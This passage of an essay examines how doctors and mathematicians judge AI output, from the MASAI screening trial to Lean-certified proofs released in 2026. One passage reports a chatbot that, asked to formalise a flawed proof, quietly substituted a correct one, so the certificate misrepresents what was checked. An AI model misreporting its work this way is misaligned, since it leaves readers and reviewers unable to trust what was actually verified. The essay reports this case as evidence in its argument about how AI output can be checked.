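For the hotel reviews, people and the AI would both be wrong in 0.45 × 0.27, or 12 percent, of cases. In both tasks, therefore, each could have corrected many of the other's mistakes. People were able to take advantage of this with birds, which they recognised well. With reviews, they were barely better than chance and overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Meehl's clinicians also had trouble knowing when to depart from a formula.

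Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. This casts doubt on the common remedy of showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons. Dratsch recommends both in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probability every time, and the harm came from the middling ones.

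In almost all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that is better. Their average result was positive, but could easily have been due to chance.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the program's marks available to them.

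Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. False alarms were only slightly more common. The study compared whole screening procedures, so it doesn't separate the effect of directing the second reader to riskier images from the effect of the AI's marks on the images.

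Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The researchers waited two years for these cases, then reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI screening was not worse, which was its aim.

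Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later or not at all. Earlier treatment may still have helped many of these women, but the trial's results can't yet show how many.

MASAI is better evidence that AI can help patients than the laboratory experiments are. It doesn't contradict them, because the hospitals had decided in advance how the AI's score would affect the work, so no radiologist had to judge how many readers a mammogram should have.

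### What happens without the AI

A doctor who uses AI every day may lose some of the skill she needs to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

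Critics replied that the study was not a randomised trial. The patients in the two periods were different people, and other things had changed at the clinics. The clinics were also doing many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. These objections are serious, and a fall of 6 points within a few months seems large for doctors with that much practice.

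If the fall is real, it may be a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less actively when no box appears. If so, her detection rate should recover after a few weeks without the tool. A randomised trial could test this by withdrawing the AI from some doctors and tracking their detection rates. The distinction matters for training, because a young doctor who has always had the tool would have no earlier skill to recover.

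### Doctors with language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can discuss a case and give reasons. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, while the doctors used it as they pleased, which may partly explain why the doctors who used GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

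Qazi and colleagues (2025) then tested wrong advice from a newer version. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, written cases with the model's recommendations. For one group, half the recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received only correct recommendations. Like Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, this one shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

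MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians, who did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. People without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Unlike them, the clinicians could check the advice against their own knowledge of the disease.

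The models in these trials are already old, and newer ones will probably score higher on written cases. That would not by itself make doctors with AI better than AI alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' results, people added most when they outperformed the AI, which happens less often with a better model. A doctor still has information the model may lack, such as what she observes in the patient and answers that nobody wrote down. Written cases leave this information out. Similarly, the AI in Agarwal and colleagues' study did not have the clinical history that helped the radiologists.

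## Mathematicians judging proofs found by machine

A mathematician can check a proof step by step, and if every step is sound, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI, by contrast, may wait years to learn which of them was right. Of the three grounds for accepting an answer (the source's record, its reasons and a direct check), the direct check is stronger in mathematics than in almost any other field. But since 1976, some proofs have been too long for any person to check.

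### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than 1,000 hours of computing. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and showed that such a map with the fewest possible regions must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original map, which therefore didn't need five.

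Nobody could check the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem therefore changed what a proof is. Until then proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole argument and see that it was right. Appel and Haken's readers had to assume that the machine had run properly, which is an empirical matter, like the reliability of a telescope. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought its proof brought a kind of experiment into mathematics.

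Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and so had always assumed that these were done correctly. A surveyable proof can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of this theorem in 1879, and it was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was right that mathematicians were now trusting something that most of them had not examined. In 2005 Georges Gonthier reduced that problem by checking a simplified version of the whole argument, including the calculations, with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

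### Ninety-nine percent certain

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it even though its twelve referees, after several years of work, could not certify all the calculations. They reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but were too exhausted to continue checking it.

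The referees' 99 percent was a feeling, since they had no series of similar proofs to test it against. Hales was not satisfied either. He and about twenty collaborators rewrote the proof so that proof assistants could check it, and finished in 2014. They had to correct errors along the way, but the theorem held. The referees' judgement had been good, though it took 16 years to confirm the proof.

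### What Lean checks

Many of the machine proofs of 2026, though not most, come with a version written in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. Lean's library defines an even number as some number added to itself, so the next two lines name those numbers m and n, with a = m + m and b = n + n. The last line gives m + n as the number that, added to itself, makes a + b. A routine called omega fills in the arithmetic. Lean translates the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If the author had given m + m instead, Lean would have rejected the proof.

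The check is the same whether a student or a language model wrote the proof. Readers still have to trust a program, as Tymoczko said, but the program is small, many people have examined it, and others can write their own version to test it.

People must still check some parts of a Lean proof themselves. Lean's "sorry" command lets an author skip a step, and authors can also add their own assumptions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists both among the things a reader must look for. Both are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what the author meant.

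Perfect numbers show how this can go wrong. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether an odd perfect number exists is a famous old question. Suppose someone writing the definition in Lean forgets to exclude the number itself. The divisors of any number n above 1 then add up to at least n + 1, so no number above 1 is "perfect", odd or even. Lean would accept a proof of this in a few lines, and the proof would be correct, but it wouldn't answer the famous question.

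A reader can catch this by reading only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is worth knowing.

### A certificate for a different proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid motion can start from a smooth flow and break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find a proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI published the Lean proof along with a paper for people to read.

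A proof that a chatbot writes in Lean can differ from the argument it was asked to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. (At x = 0 those factors give −1, but the expression equals 1.) The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might think the original argument was sound.

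One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m in terms of another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, because its bound is derived differently. A later estimate also differs between the paper and the code, in both form and proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

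Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but the proof in the paper remains uncertain. This matters mainly to readers who want to learn the method rather than just the answer, because they will be relying on the paper, which Lean did not check.

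Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a program that does well on ordinary papers. *Unit* (2026) suggests a more modest aid, in which each named lemma in the text corresponds to one named item in the formal proof, so a reader can compare the two piece by piece.

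### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and it warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low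 error rate.

By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He was worried about the majority of results, which had not been formalised.

A check of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems supports him. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool, OSVerify, found a non-trivial mistake in every preprint, and that experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, as Hales's did, but eleven papers are a small sample. Even if 24 percent of such papers had a false main conclusion, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding none in a sample of eleven (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

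When one language model checks another's work, serious errors can go unnoticed, as a case in the same source shows. Q. Tang used AI to write a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by OpenAI's models found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that broke the proof again. Similar models probably miss similar errors, so a second or third clean review adds less assurance than an independent one would. If the three reviews had been independent, and each had a 50% chance of missing the error, all three would have missed it only one time in eight. Anyone who counts such reviews as independent makes the same mistake as the radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

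Even a Lean proof may cover less than a manuscript's main claim. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent, and counted 19 whose main result was labelled as formalised, but did not run Lean on them. For the Mahler conjecture, which concerns the volumes of convex shapes, the manuscripts claim to prove both the symmetric and the general case, but the survey lists a formal proof only for the symmetric one.

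Lean also can't check how a proof came about. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds, which they would need to know to judge a proof that nobody has checked.

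### Proofs that nobody understands

One of the 722 manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles to that work didn't apply, and it relied on a bizarre new code, which she called "alien craziness". She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

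Within weeks, mathematicians had two more certified results of this kind. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It had asked five physicists to examine the result before release. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem, and said in November that they were satisfied. The code has about a million lines, and a separate written proof has 1,147 pages. The physicists said they did not claim to fully understand it.

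They also used OpenAI's Astra to help understand the Lean code, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result*. This weakens their check a little, because a model might misdescribe a definition and they might believe it. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at New York University, thought the review would have been quicker in public. The code is now public, so others can compare its statement with the problem.

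On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several checkers, including some in other programming languages, so an error in one kernel could hardly have let a false proof through. Experts could check the statement quickly because it takes only a few lines of Lean and Mathlib already contained the main definition.

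This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, stronger than twelve exhausted referees could give, but it does not by itself give mathematicians the understanding they normally get from a proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

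Even a short proof can be puzzling. In July 2026 an AI model helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can reverse a transformation given by polynomials. A brief calculation verifies the counterexample, so Tymoczko would have had no objection to it. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao said that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself. Chuma and colleagues also quote his complaint that people who obtain results by prompting an AI often can't answer questions about them or give talks, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. A chess engine's moves can need explaining in the same way, though a player can at least play on from a move to see what follows.

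Some mathematicians use results before anyone understands them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him technical difficulties in his own work. But the proof had not been verified, and he wasn't sure that anyone understood it. Xie lists no Lean proof for it. Until there is one, or a specialist works through the argument, anything that depends on the proof is only as reliable as the model, whose track record is unknown.

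### Which proofs to read first

Nobody can read 722 manuscripts, so mathematicians have to choose which to read before they know which are sound. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified ones first. Others choose by taste. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on number theory and Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, one of them formalised, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). His judgement may prove too harsh if somebody finds a use for one of the other 23.

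Mathematicians also commonly screen proofs by the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that as a journal editor he would have thrown one paper straight into the bin. This rule is sensible for letters from strangers, because a person who has solved a famous problem can usually explain the solution, but it works badly for proofs found by machine. A reader who applied it would have rejected the Unique Games paper, whose theorem has a Lean certificate.

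Plausibility is a better guide for proofs that Lean has not checked. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model produces a convincing proof for 20 percent of true statements and 1 percent of false ones. If experts had given a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, a convincing proof raises that to

(0.9 × 0.20) / (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99 percent.

If the experts had given the result only a 10 percent chance of being true, the same kind of proof would raise that to 69 percent, so a surprising result deserves closer checking. Once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, the experts' initial estimate hardly matters.

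How good are those guesses? The table compares what specialists expected with what the machines' proofs claim. The first three results have Lean proofs.

| Question | What experts expected | Machine's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Does Yang–Mills theory exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
| Can a computer with very little memory do without random choices? | Yes | Yes |
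| Can every quantum operation be efficient with the right classical helper? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can be, true? | Yes | No |

Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues had. The last two rows would count against the experts only if other people confirm the proofs. These are also the cases that Aaronson and journalists found worth mentioning, which makes surprises look more common than they are.

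A conjecture is a recorded guess, so Xie's survey offers another rough test of mathematicians' intuition. Its headings list ten named conjectures as proved and five as refuted, not counting Borsuk's, which mathematicians already knew to be false in high dimensions. If all the manuscripts are correct, two-thirds of the guesses were right, which is better than a coin toss, though perhaps worse than mathematicians had hoped. But famous problems left open for decades are the hard ones, and some of these conjectures had long had doubters.

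Experts have been much worse at judging how soon a machine would find a proof. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that specialists had written to test AI. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but specialists rejected one it had been confident about. Howlett's *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026) concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In August Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, called ten new OpenAI results "big news". Less than a year earlier, he had shown that the company misread his site when it claimed to have solved ten Erdős problems, because its model had only found existing papers.

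Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge announced his proof the next month. Mathematicians had learned over many years which statements tend to be true, but they had seen machines do serious research for only a few months, so they had little experience for judging how hard a problem would be for a machine.
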